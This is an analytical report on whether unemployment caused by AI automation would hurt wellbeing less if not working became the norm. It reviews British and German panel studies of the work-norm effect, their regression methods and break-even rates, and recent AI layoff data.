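# Would mass automation hurt less once not working becomes the norm?

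## Why losing work lowers wellbeing, and what a changed norm could alter

People who lose a job and cannot find another become, on average, less satisfied with their lives and more anxious and depressed, and the lost pay accounts for only part of the drop. Social scientists have documented this since the 1930s. More recently, several economists found that, in some surveys, unemployment lowers a person's wellbeing less where many other people are also unemployed. Their usual explanation, called the norm effect in this report, is that high unemployment weakens the work norm, the shared expectation that adults who can work should work. Neighbours enforce this norm through disapproval, and individuals enforce it on themselves through shame. Neighbours who are out of work themselves have less standing to disapprove.

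Some writers on artificial intelligence extend the idea to a future in which machines do most paid work, a situation no survey has covered. Not working would then become ordinary and, by their reasoning, easier to bear.

In this research, an unemployed person has no job, wants one and is looking for one. Someone who is neither working nor looking, such as a pensioner, a full-time parent or a person who has given up the search, is out of the labour force. Mass automation could produce large numbers of either, and the two groups feel differently about not working.

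### Two readings of the evidence

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) makes a qualified case for hope. The four researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, reviewed research in psychology, sociology and economics on people who do not work or do not need to: the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They write that high regional unemployment reduces the distress of the unemployed, and that this "may herald potential future shifts around the stigma of non-work" if AI displaces people on a large scale. They do not expect such a shift soon. If automation takes some people's jobs and leaves most others alone, they think the old norm will survive and the displaced will feel its full effect. They suggest that expectations "could radically shift" only in a future where the whole of society has stopped living by work.

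The support for this inference is thin and rests largely on one British study, which found unemployment less harmful to people whose partner, household or regional peers of the same sex were also unemployed. The description fits a 2003 paper by Andrew Clark, but the review's reference list gives a 2010 paper by Clark, Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel. A footnote in the review cites a less hopeful finding from Danish plant closures, where losing a job raised the risk of death more in areas of high unemployment. That finding concerns mortality rather than how people feel, but a norm that reduced shame would be little comfort if people still died sooner.

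The case against comes from Chris Said (2026), in *You don't want luxury unemployment*, a short blog post about the prospect of white-collar joblessness. Said argues that neither general prosperity nor general joblessness would remove the harm. On prosperity, the post cites a 1998 study by Winkelmann in which people whose household income fell a lot after job loss were only slightly worse off mentally than people whose income fell a little. It also cites figures from Clark's work of 1994: unemployment raised the rate of poor wellbeing by 77 percent among people with little education and by 100 percent among the highly educated, who presumably had more savings. (Those are relative increases, so they depend on where each group started.)

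On general joblessness, Said points to people who stop working by choice. Nobody has humiliated them, yet their life satisfaction falls 64 percent as much as that of people who stop against their will. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a forty-year-old who quits in a country where nearly everyone works still lives under the work norm and still gets asked what he does. Some people also leave "voluntarily" because they are ill or have a parent to look after. In one study of retirement that Chan and colleagues describe, wellbeing changed little for about 70 percent of retirees, and most of the rest dipped and recovered. Retirees differ from quitters in many ways, including that hardly anyone expects them to have a job. So the 64 percent figure does not show how much life satisfaction a quitter would lose in a country where few people worked.

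Winkelmann's result also leaves open why losing work lowers wellbeing. If most of the harm has nothing to do with money, it could come from idleness and lost purpose, as Said believes, and those would persist even if public opinion changed. It could also come from shame, which might fade if not working became the norm.

### How far AI had displaced workers by December 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent, or 7.8 million people, in November 2025 to 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million, in November 2026, according to official figures in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. The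 count misses hiring freezes and posts left empty when workers leave. The bank used a model that tries to include such losses, and estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. But companies blamed AI for 28 percent of the cuts they announced in November, and consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology firms in doing so (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). Goldman expects the larger effect after 2027, with up to 9 percent of workers displaced over the whole transition (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

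Displacement so far has been uneven. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked the payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. A graduate who cannot get a first job in one of these occupations is therefore surrounded by people with jobs, including older people doing the work the graduate wanted. The norm effect does not help that graduate, and even at Goldman's 9 percent, most people's neighbours would still be going to work. The inference about norms concerns a society in which few people work at all.

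### How large the average harm is

Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 studies that followed working-age adults over time. Unemployed people had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress than people in regular employment, by 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.30). If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average unemployed person has more of them than about 58 percent of employed people. This average difference is modest, and individual effects probably range from barely noticeable to severely harmful. Finding work again reduced symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations in before-and-after comparisons of the same people, and by 0.27 relative to the change in a comparison group. The reviewers rated the certainty of all these estimates as low.

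Older figures look much worse. A meta-analysis cited in *Factors associated with differences in perceived health among German long-term unemployed* reported psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people and 16 percent of employed people. This raw comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unemployment, because distress also causes people to lose their jobs. Studies of plant closures help isolate it, since a closing factory dismisses workers regardless of their mental health, and they still find that job loss does harm.

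In the pooled analysis, about 89 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. This variation matters more for the norm effect than the average does, because the norm effect requires unemployment to hurt more in certain places and for certain people. Some of the variation may reflect such differences, but some will come from differences in method.

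Unemployment also clearly lowers life satisfaction, a person's own rating of life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, but it may not lower mood during the day. Some research that Chan and colleagues cite found that unemployed people rated their lives much lower than employed people did, yet felt about as good from hour to hour because they spent less time on work they disliked and more on leisure. They seem to be judging their lives against some standard, which suggests that a norm may be involved. The harm can also outlast the unemployment, an effect researchers call scarring. A recent American study disputed that scarring exists, but a later German study using the same methods found lower wellbeing at least five years after people had returned to work.

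### Four accounts of the harm

Researchers explain the harm in four main ways, and the explanations part company over what happens when joblessness spreads.

The psychologist David Fryer argued in a 1986 paper that unemployment harms people mainly through financial strain, which restricts their agency. Someone who does not know whether she can pay the rent in March cannot plan for the summer. If Fryer is right, having neighbours who are also broke does not help her, and it may make things worse because she cannot borrow from them. Reliable money would help whether or not working is the norm. Some evidence supports this. More generous unemployment benefits in American states weakened the link between unemployment and suicide. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.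 Savings protected people in the United States but made no difference in Europe.

Winkelmann's finding that the size of the income loss hardly matters may not contradict all this, because Fryer's theory is about households that become financially insecure, however much income they lose. A household can lose a third of its income and remain secure, or lose a tenth and start missing payments. The theory also implies that a state payment would have to be dependable as well as adequate. Chan and colleagues worry about this too, and illustrate it with late divorce. Women's standard of living falls further than men's (by 45 percent on average, compared with 21 percent) because many of the women had given up their own earnings to raise children.

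On another account, unemployment hurts largely because it may last, and each additional jobseeker makes that more likely. Rising unemployment would then hurt the unemployed more and frighten people who still have jobs. AI could worsen prospects more than an ordinary recession does, because laid-off workers normally hope to return to the same kind of job, and automation may eliminate it. People displaced from AI-exposed jobs already take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over fare worst, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Poor prospects would stop mattering only if people stopped wanting jobs. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working after they won, which suggests that the wish to work is deep-seated. But they lived in societies with a strong work norm, so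 that norm may partly explain their choice.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had taken part in a famous study of an Austrian village without work, argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity from them. She thought that losing these latent functions of work was the main cause of distress. Having many other people out of work would mostly not make up for that loss. It would give an unemployed person more company, but no more structure to the day. The latent functions would have to be supplied in other ways, though small amounts may be enough. Some studies of older adults find benefits from an hour or two of volunteering a week.

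Creed and Macintyre compared Fryer's theory with Jahoda's in a 2001 survey of unemployed Australians. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The results partly support both theories, but Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, and depressed people may judge their finances more bleakly. Unlike a timetable, status exists only in other people's opinions, so it is the one latent function that a changed norm could plausibly restore.

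The remaining explanation is the work norm itself. If losing work hurts because people fall short of what others expect, the harm should shrink as fewer people meet that expectation. No other explanation predicts less harm simply because more people are out of work. The differences between men and women fit this explanation. Across many studies, men suffer more from losing work, presumably because people blame them more for it and because fewer of them have another role to fall back on. In a German study, living with a partner made the drop in life satisfaction larger for unemployed men and smaller for unemployed women. The explanation is vague, however, about whose expectations count. If the neighbours' expectations matter, the norm could weaken within a few years of a factory closing. But if people learn the norm in childhood and keep it, those who lose their jobs to automation might still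 feel ashamed in a town where nobody blames them, and only their children would benefit.

All four accounts can be true at once. If they are, a weaker norm would remove one part of the harm, and Chan and colleagues would be disagreeing with Said about how big that part is.

### The test in the panel studies

Most of the evidence on the norm effect comes from panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. Researchers match each person to the unemployment rate of his or her area and fit an equation of this form:

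wellbeing = b1 × unemployed + b2 × local rate + b3 × (unemployed × local rate) + controls

"Unemployed" equals 1 for an unemployed person and 0 for an employed one. The controls are things like age, health and income. For an employed person the terms with b1 and b3 vanish, which leaves b2 × rate. For an unemployed person all three stay, which gives b1 + b2 × rate + b3 × rate. Subtract the one from the other and b2 drops out:

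wellbeing gap = b1 + b3 × local rate

The wellbeing gap is the difference in wellbeing between unemployed and employed people who are otherwise alike. The coefficient b1, which is the gap at a local unemployment rate of zero, is negative in nearly all data. The norm effect requires the interaction coefficient, b3, to be positive, so that the gap shrinks as the local rate rises. At the break-even rate, −b1/b3, the fitted line predicts equal wellbeing for the two groups.

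With invented values of b1 = −1.0 and b3 = +0.04 per percentage point on the 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, the gap is −0.8 at 5 percent local unemployment and −0.6 at 10 percent, and the break-even rate is 25 percent. If local rates in the survey ranged from 3 to 15 percent, that break-even rate is an extrapolation. When researchers measure the local rate as a distance from its average, as some do, −b1/b3 is also a distance from the average. Some British studies use the GHQ-12, a twelve-question screen for psychological distress, scored so that higher numbers mean more distress, which reverses the signs of the coefficients.

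The gap can close without the unemployed feeling any better. With the same invented numbers, if b2 is zero, employed people are equally satisfied at every unemployment rate, and the unemployed become more satisfied as the rate rises until they catch up at 25 percent. If b2 is −0.04, the unemployed gain nothing as the rate rises, because b2 and b3 cancel. Instead, the satisfaction of the employed falls by a full point between zero and 25 percent, to the level of the unemployed. The gap and the break-even rate are identical in the two cases, so b3 alone can't show whether the unemployed feel better as the rate rises; that depends on b2 as well. The second case is plausible, since Chan and colleagues cite studies in which other people's unemployment lowered the wellbeing of those in work, perhaps through insecurity, guilt, or being stuck in jobs they would otherwise have left.

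The regression also estimates only the sum of two opposing effects, because worse job prospects lower b3 and a weaker norm raises it. A b3 of zero could mean that norms do not matter, or that they matter just enough to offset a very bad job market. A positive b3 could also have other causes. When unemployment is high, the unemployed may have more company during the day. They may also blame themselves less for losing a job in a slump, even if everyone still believes in work as firmly as before.

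The mix of people who are unemployed also changes with the unemployment rate. In a boom town, people without work more often have long-standing troubles, while in a slump they include many who happened to work somewhere that closed. A simple comparison could therefore find a smaller wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people in a slump, even if norms had no effect. A fixed-effects model corrects for much of this by comparing the same person at different times, which removes the influence of anything stable about that person. It cannot remove the influence of things that change along with the job, such as an illness that led to the dismissal.

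Finally, the local unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. American unemployment fell in November 2026 even though the number of jobs also fell, because about 178,000 people left the labour force that month; the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A country in which hardly anyone worked, or hoped to, could therefore have an unemployment rate close to zero. At that rate, the equation would predict the largest wellbeing gap for the few people still looking for work, and it would make no prediction about everyone else.

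## British regions and neighbourhoods: the studies that found the effect

Economists first reported the norm effect in Britain. In *Unhappiness and Unemployment* (1994), Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald used the first year of the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 10,000 adults. For each region, they compared the distress that unemployed and employed people reported on the GHQ-12. The gap was smaller in the regions with the most unemployment. They wrote that unemployment was "relatively more unpleasant the less there is of it". At the time, unemployment was generally lower in the south and east of England.

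With one year of data they could not tell whether high unemployment had made being out of work less painful or had put people out of work who were happier to begin with. Clark (2003) returned to the question in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, with seven years of data from the same survey. He looked at three groups whose opinion might matter to an unemployed person: people in the same region, the partner and the rest of the household. In each case the unemployed felt better when more of these other people were out of work too. The association was far stronger for men than for women, and it remained after Clark controlled for stable differences between people. An earlier draft with the same title (Clark, 2001) also reported that other people's unemployment often lowered the wellbeing of those who had jobs.

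### The theory and the break-even rate for men

Clark took the theory from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1980 modelled how a custom can survive even when keeping it costs people money. In Akerlof's model, anyone who breaks the custom loses reputation, and loses more of it the more people believe in the custom. Clark treated having a job as the custom and gave the loss a very simple form:

reputation = −(own unemployment) × (1 − share of others unemployed)

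The variable for own unemployment is 1 for an unemployed person and 0 for a working one, so people with jobs lose no reputation. An unemployed person loses 0.95 units of reputation where 5 percent of the others are unemployed and 0.60 where 40 percent are, and the loss reaches zero only where nobody works.

Mavridis (2012), in *Can Subjective Well-Being Predict Unemployment Duration?*, repeated Clark's test on sixteen years of the same survey, from 1991 to 2006. Mavridis scored the GHQ-12 from 0 to 12 and took off a point for each question on which a person reported distress, so that higher scores are better. A fixed-effects model gave this result for men:

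wellbeing gap = −1.559 + 0.043 × regional unemployment rate (in percent)

Unemployed men therefore score 1.34 points below employed men at 5 percent unemployment and 1.13 points below at 10 percent. The break-even rate, at which the gap would close, is 1.559 / 0.043, or about 36 percent. No British region came near that in those years, and the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.043 coefficient runs from about 0.001 to 0.085, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 18 percent to far above 100. The coefficient was negative and not statistically significant for women, and close to zero (0.005) for both sexes together.

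The line also cannot continue up to 100 percent unemployment, where it would put unemployed men 2.7 points above employed men. People in paid jobs already average 10.3, so that would exceed the scale's maximum of 12. The line is steeper than Clark's own formula allows, too. Under that formula, the gap would close at 100 percent if shame were the only harm in unemployment, and would never close if there were other harms. A break-even rate of 36 percent makes sense only if men would enjoy unemployment more than work once the shame had gone, or if something besides reputation improves for unemployed men as their numbers grow. More likely, the effect is real over the range of unemployment rates Britain had and levels off somewhere above it.

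### A partner out of work

The partner result is larger and, for men, much more certain. In Mavridis's fixed-effects estimates, unemployment lowers a man's wellbeing by about 1.8 points if his partner has a job and by about 1.0 if she is unemployed too. Even allowing for the small benefit a man gets from having a working partner, an unemployed man feels about 0.7 points better if his partner is also jobless. An unemployed woman feels about 0.3 points worse if her partner is jobless, because his job would raise her wellbeing considerably and his joblessness does little to ease the effect of her own.

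Money can't explain the result for men, since a couple who have lost two wages are poorer than a couple who have lost one. A weaker work norm in the region can't explain it well either, because men with working and jobless partners live in the same regions. The remaining explanations lie within the household, in having someone around during the day and not being the only one who isn't earning. Mass automation would leave many couples with both partners out of work, and on these figures it would hurt the husbands less than the wives.

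### Does less pain keep people out of work?

Clark also found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were somewhat more likely to look for new ones, and less likely to remain unemployed. Clark used this finding and the norm effect to offer a psychological explanation of hysteresis, the tendency of unemployment to stay high after the original shock has passed.

If a large employer closes and local unemployment jumps, losing a job there hurts less than before, because more of the neighbours have lost theirs. People who are less unhappy search less hard and stay unemployed longer, so unemployment stays high and the norm of working stays weak. The next person to lose a job is then under less pressure to find another. This could lead to what Clark calls polarisation, where two similar towns diverge, one with high unemployment that people tolerate and the other with low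 unemployment and a good deal of shame for the few without jobs.

The loop is plausible, and Mavridis's figures allow a rough estimate of its strength. Of the people whose score fell by more than a point when they lost their jobs, 62 percent had looked for work in the previous week, compared with 55 percent of those whose score held steady or rose. When the fall was one point smaller, unemployment lasted about 0.3 months, or nine days, longer. If regional unemployment rises by ten percentage points, the fall for men shrinks by 0.43 points, which implies about four extra days without a job. The same rise in regional unemployment was associated with four and a half extra months of unemployment for other reasons, most obviously that more people were competing for each vacancy.

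GHQ-12 scores are noisy, and the survey collected them only once a year, so the true link between distress and time out of work may be several times stronger than Mavridis's estimate. Even then, distress would have a weak effect on time out of work compared with the shortage of jobs. Anne Gielen and Jan van Ours, who ran a similar test on German data, found that people who suffered more searched more but did not find work any sooner. The argument also assumes that there are jobs to go back to. If machines had taken most of them, a more relaxed attitude to job search would do society very little harm.

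Clark (2006), in *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration*, examined three large European panels from the 1990s and found little sign that people get used to unemployment as the months pass. An unemployed man in a high-unemployment region may be less unhappy from the start, but he doesn't become much less unhappy over time.

### Neighbourhoods of 1,500 people

A region is a poor stand-in for the people whose disapproval might bother someone. The United Kingdom has only twelve, and a former mining village can share one with a prosperous university town. Howley and Knight (2021), in *Staying Down with the Joneses*, used areas with about 1,500 residents each, of which England has more than 32,000. They took 227,785 observations from a newer panel survey, Understanding Society, covering 2009 to 2018. To each person they attached an official figure for the share of working-age neighbours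 who were out of work against their will. They scored the GHQ-12 from 0 to 36, again with higher scores meaning better wellbeing, and their fixed-effects model gave:

wellbeing gap = −1.96 + 2.52 × share of neighbours out of work (from 0 to 1)

In the neighbourhoods with the least joblessness, where 4 percent are out of work, the gap is 1.96 − 2.52 × 0.04, or 1.86 points. In those with the most, where 56 percent are out of work, the same calculation gives 0.55, and Howley and Knight report 0.52. Unemployment is thus more than three times as damaging where joblessness is lowest as where it is highest. The gap would disappear at a rate of 1.96 / 2.52, or 78 percent, which no neighbourhood in England reaches.

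That contrast makes the effect look larger than it usually is, because very few neighbourhoods are anywhere near 56 percent. Between a place with 5 percent out of work and one with 20 percent, a large difference, the gap falls by one fifth, from 1.83 points to 1.46. The 2.52 is very uncertain too. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4, so the break-even rate might be 45 percent or might not exist.

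Much of the narrowing also comes from people with jobs feeling worse. Howley and Knight's coefficient for neighbourhood joblessness is −1.33, so when joblessness rises from 4 to 56 percent, the employed lose about 0.7 points and the unemployed gain about 0.6. This split is rough because the −1.33 is not statistically significant. Still, the unemployed do seem to gain something in absolute terms, which is more than the norm effect requires. That is surprising, given how much harder it must be to find work in such places.

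Howley and Knight also split the GHQ-12 into three parts and ran the model on life satisfaction, which respondents to this survey rate from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Gap with no neighbours out of work | Interaction coefficient | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHQ-12, whole score | −1.96 | 2.52 | 78% |
| Anxiety | −0.62 | 0.63 | 98% |
| Social dysfunction | −0.82 | 1.22 | 67% |
| Self-esteem | −0.51 | 0.69 | 74% |
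| Life satisfaction | −0.31 | 0.52 | 60% |

Anxiety responds least to neighbours' joblessness, and its coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level. One would expect this if jobless neighbours relieve a person's shame but not their worry about paying the rent. But the estimates differ by less than their margins of error, so this is weak evidence at best.

### Men, older people and people who talk to their neighbours

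The interaction coefficient was 3.2 for men and 1.77 for women, and the women's figure was not statistically significant. Howley and Knight's explanation is that unemployment carries more stigma for men, so men gain more when the stigma lifts. Clark found the same pattern in the regional data. But the difference between the two coefficients could easily be chance, and an earlier version of the study, *The externality cost of neighbour's at work* (Howley and Knight, 2016), found effects of similar size in both sexes using five waves of the same survey. The evidence for a stronger effect in men comes more from the older regional studies than from this one.

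The effect also seems to be stronger in older people. The coefficient was 3.35 for people over 45 and 2.12 for everyone else, and it fell further in younger groups, to 1.23 for those under 35. Among the over-45s in the most jobless neighbourhoods, the unemployed felt hardly any worse than the employed. Howley and Knight suggest that young people take low local unemployment as a sign they will find a job soon, which offsets the embarrassment of not having one yet, while older people expect less from the job market and depend more on the neighbourhood for company. If so, the effect is weakest among people at the start of their careers, the group whose employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen furthest behind.

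Two smaller results are better evidence that neighbours themselves are involved. In the 2016 version, unemployment hurt men less if they thought of themselves as similar to the people living around them, though it made no such difference to women. Howley and Knight (2018), in *Taking pleasure from neighbours' misfortune*, found that unemployed people gained more from their neighbours' joblessness if they regularly stopped to talk to people in the neighbourhood. Someone who never speaks to the neighbours has less reason to care whether they work. In that version they wrote less about norms and more about comparison, in which unemployed people feel relatively better off when they see others in the same position. That could happen even if everyone on the street still thought adults ought to work.

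### What else could narrow the gap

Howley and Knight compare how much less content people become when they lose work in neighbourhoods with high and low joblessness. Their neighbourhood figures all come from a single official release in 2015, so the study has no data on joblessness rising within a neighbourhood. They say they were not trying to estimate a causal effect of neighbourhood unemployment. Their fixed-effects model removes lasting differences in how content people are, but not differences in how much they valued their jobs.

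This gap in the argument is serious because the jobs probably do differ. Howley and Knight cite Australian research in which people in the worst jobs, with little security or control and unfair pay, had mental health as bad as unemployed people's, or worse. If residents of high-unemployment neighbourhoods more often hold such jobs, they lose less when the job ends, whatever their neighbours think of unemployment. The lower wellbeing of employed people in those neighbourhoods fits this reading well. The results on talking to neighbours don't fit it, and they are the best reason to think job quality is not the whole explanation.

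People also choose where to live, as far as they can afford to. The 2016 version of the study raises the possibility that the long-term unemployed move to places where others are out of work because life is more comfortable there. That would be a kind of norm effect, but one that benefits people who sought it out. It would be weak evidence about how people would fare in a town where an employer had replaced half the workforce with software and nobody had moved.

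The official figure for people out of work includes those who would like a job but are too ill or disabled to do one, or who are looking after someone. A neighbourhood with a high figure might therefore have few jobseekers and many people who are ill or disabled. Hardly anyone blames a sick neighbour for not working, so it isn't obvious that the work norm is weaker there. For studying automation, however, the broad count has one advantage over the ordinary unemployment rate, since it doesn't drop people merely because they have stopped looking for work.

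The wording of the GHQ-12 could produce part of the result. Several of its questions ask how people have been feeling lately compared with usual. A man who has been miserable for two years can truthfully answer that he is under strain "no more than usual", and so score better than someone who became miserable last month. Unemployment lasts longer where it is more common, so more of the unemployed there will have had time for feeling bad to become their "usual". But two findings suggest that this problem is minor. The life satisfaction question doesn't mention "usual" and shows the same pattern, and Mavridis found that people's GHQ-12 scores did not improve as they spent longer out of work.

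### Attempts at a better test

Two studies from 2013 dealt with some of these weaknesses. Gathergood (2013), in *An instrumental variable approach to unemployment, psychological health and social norm effects*, addressed the problem that distress can cause job loss as well as follow from it. The method relies on a factor that makes people more likely to become unemployed but does not otherwise affect their mental health, and uses only the unemployment that this factor accounts for. Gathergood found that people in poor psychological health were indeed more likely to become unemployed. Unemployment also made psychological health considerably worse, but this harm was largely offset in localities with higher unemployment. Besides the GHQ-12, Gathergood used people's own reports of anxiety-related conditions. The study makes it much harder to argue that the harm is just unhappy people losing their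 jobs. It does less to show why the harm varies from place to place, since isolating the effect of a person's own unemployment does not by itself isolate the effect of their neighbours' unemployment.

Flint, Shelton and colleagues (2013), in *Do local unemployment rates modify the effect of individual labour market status*, used a better measure of local unemployment. They followed 10,702 people in England and Wales through the British Household Panel, across 347 local authority districts. For each district, they measured the share of working-age residents claiming unemployment benefit every year, which excluded the sick people and carers whom Howley and Knight counted. They also separated people in secure jobs from those in insecure ones, and adjusted for each person's distress a year earlier. Living in a high-unemployment district gave unemployed people some protection, though they remained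 substantially more distressed than people in secure jobs. Two quite different counts of the jobless therefore lead to the same result, which makes the objection about sick people and carers much weaker. However, the districts had about 165,000 people on average, which is large for a neighbourhood.

Flint and colleagues also cite older research on suicide, which is harder to mismeasure than mood. In Edinburgh between 1968 and 1987, unemployed people had lower rates of suicide and attempted suicide in areas with high unemployment than in areas with low unemployment. A similar study in Italy had a similar result. These studies compared areas and didn't follow individuals, but they suggest that the pattern isn't only a matter of how people answer questionnaires.

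The 2008 financial crisis was closer to what people imagine when they talk about automation, because unemployment rose quickly and people had not chosen it. *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* (2020) followed 15,798 people across 249 British districts from 1998 to 2014. Before the recession, unemployment did less harm in high-unemployment districts, as earlier studies had found. During the recession, living in such a district no longer reduced the harm. Overall, unemployment was about as harmful as before, or very slightly less.

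Across the country, unemployment became at most slightly less painful. A hopeful explanation is that where the unemployed lived no longer mattered so much because redundancies were on the news every night, which gave them an excuse everywhere. That alone should have made unemployment clearly less painful, but worse job prospects may have cancelled out whatever people gained in sympathy. Either way, a few years of widespread job loss did not ease unemployment for the newly unemployed the way decades of it seem to have done in the older high-unemployment districts. German data give even less support to the idea that unemployment hurts less when it is common, since economists using the same survey have reached opposite conclusions.

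### Looking for a culture of worklessness

All of these studies infer the norm from the number of people out of work. None of them directly measured what the neighbours thought about working, although researchers elsewhere have tried to. If the inference is right, the work norm should be weakest where joblessness has lasted longest.

British politicians had spoken of families in which three generations had never worked. For *Are 'Cultures of Worklessness' Passed Down the Generations?* (2012), Tracy Shildrick, Robert MacDonald and colleagues looked for such families in very poor neighbourhoods of Glasgow and Middlesbrough, both of which had lost much of their heavy industry, and found none. They instead interviewed parents and grown-up children in twenty families with long-term joblessness in two generations. The parents said they would rather have a job than live on benefits. The main reason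 they were out of work was a combination of problems that come with long-term poverty, above all poor health. They wanted their children to work, and the children wanted to avoid ending up like their parents.

Interviews with twenty families cannot show how common an attitude is, and people may tell a researcher what they think a respectable person would say. But someone who feels obliged to say it is still subject to the norm. In 2013 Shildrick and MacDonald published another paper, on how people in poverty talk about poverty. Many denied being poor, compared themselves with others close by and blamed "the poor" for being poor. Howley and Knight cite that paper as evidence that people judge themselves against those nearby, and it does support that idea. It gives much less support to the idea that jobless neighbours judge one another less harshly.

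The confusion may start with Clark's formula. Akerlof's model distinguishes between keeping a custom and believing in it, and a person who breaks the custom loses more reputation the more others believe in it. Clark used the share of people in work as a proxy for that belief. In the Glasgow and Middlesbrough families, few people had kept the custom of working, but nearly all still believed in it. If these families are typical, the smaller wellbeing gap in places like theirs owes little to a changed opinion of work. It would have more to do with having company during the day, having worse jobs to lose, and being able to say truthfully that there are no jobs nearby.

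Mass automation would give almost everyone that last excuse, which might help a good deal. The norm itself seems likely to change more slowly. After years without work, these parents were still teaching their children to want a job, which casts some doubt on the hope that people who grow up among jobless adults will not learn to be ashamed of joblessness. But the parents lived in a country where most adults had a job and where getting one was still the usual way out of poverty.

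## Germany: two opposite answers from one survey

Germany should be a good place to test for a norm effect. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, members of the same households have rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year since 1984. Over that time, unemployment has ranged from under 3 percent in parts of the south to more than 20 percent in parts of the east. Two teams analyzed these data with nearly the same equation, but one found a norm effect in men and the other found none.

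*Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* (Clark, Knabe and Rätzel, 2009) used data from 1984 to 2006 on about 9,000 people of each sex, aged 21 to 60. Its fixed-effects model gave an interaction coefficient of +0.014 for men and −0.005 for women, so unemployment hurt men less in states where more people were unemployed, and hurt women slightly more. *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* (Oesch and Lipps, 2013) extended the data to 2010 and included 8,310 moves from work into unemployment. Its coefficient for men was +0.006 (standard error 0.005), which was not distinguishable from zero. For women it was −0.017, a clear result in the opposite direction to the norm effect.

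They also compared three states. Between 2000 and 2005, unemployment averaged less than 6 percent in Bavaria and more than 16 percent in Saxony and in Mecklenburg–West Pomerania. In all three, people's life satisfaction fell by 10 percent when they lost their jobs.

### How far the two studies really disagree

The two sets of numbers are in different units. Before running their regression, Clark and his co-authors stretched the 0-to-10 scale so that the answers would follow a bell curve, and one unit on the stretched scale is worth roughly two of the original points. The same three economists also ran the equation in ordinary points, in *Boon or Bane?* (2008), a companion paper on almost the same sample. That makes a fair comparison possible:

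| Interaction coefficient | Units | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2009 | stretched scale | +0.014 | −0.005 |
| Clark and colleagues, 2008 | points from 0 to 10 | +0.019 | −0.019 |
| Oesch and Lipps, 2013 | points from 0 to 10 | +0.006 | −0.017 |

The two teams agree almost exactly about women. They disagree about men, but by less than their conclusions suggest. Oesch and Lipps's estimate is compatible with values from about −0.004 to +0.016, and the other team's estimate of +0.019 also has a margin of error. Both could be rough measurements of a true value near 0.01. If so, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 20 percent would shrink a gap of roughly one point by about 0.15 points.

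The comparison between Bavaria and Saxony doesn't separate men from women either. If the gap shrinks for men as unemployment rises and grows about as much for women, as the 2008 figures imply, the average fall will look the same everywhere. The comparison is good evidence against a norm effect that applies to everyone, but it can't rule out one that applies only to men.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a norm effect. In the 2008 estimates, an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers an employed man's score by 0.017 points and has no statistically significant effect on an unemployed man's (+0.002). Clark and his co-authors read this as support, because higher unemployment hurts the unemployed less than the employed. Oesch and Lipps, reviewing the later journal version, list it as the opposite of Clark's British result, because unemployed men do not gain.

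### What could explain the rest

The studies differ in whom they count as employed. Oesch and Lipps put people who still had a job but would lose it within the year into a separate group. Men in that group were already 0.25 points less satisfied than men in stable jobs, presumably because they had seen the dismissal coming. The other study counts these men as employed. That would lower the average satisfaction of the employed most where layoffs are common, and so narrow the gap between them and the unemployed there, even if neighbours' attitudes to unemployment had not changed.

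Oesch and Lipps also excluded people who were already unemployed when they joined the survey, and they controlled for how long and how often a person had been out of work. Long and repeated unemployment is more common in high-unemployment states, so these choices could change the interaction coefficient, though it's hard to say in which direction.

The two papers also control for time differently. Clark and his co-authors controlled for each year, which removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole country that year. Oesch and Lipps controlled only for the decade, so the effect of a national slump can appear in their results as an effect of regional unemployment. This is probably why they estimate that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers employed women's life satisfaction by 0.028 points, compared with 0.008 in the 2008 paper.

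Everyone in a state shares one unemployment rate, so thousands of respondents supply only about fifteen different rates a year. A regression that treats each respondent as separate evidence will make its estimates look too precise. The 2009 study reports a standard error of just 0.002 on the men's coefficient and mentions no correction for this. The 2008 paper corrects for it and reports larger standard errors, but the difference between employed and unemployed men is still significant at the 1 percent level, so false precision alone can't explain the results.

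The break-even rate depends heavily on the choice of scale. For men it is about 45 percent on the stretched scale and 62 percent in ordinary points. When the 2009 study reduces the eleven answers to two categories, the rate is 78 percent, and the interaction coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level. Oesch and Lipps's estimates put the rate well above 100 percent, which can never be reached. None of these figures is reliable enough to base a forecast on.

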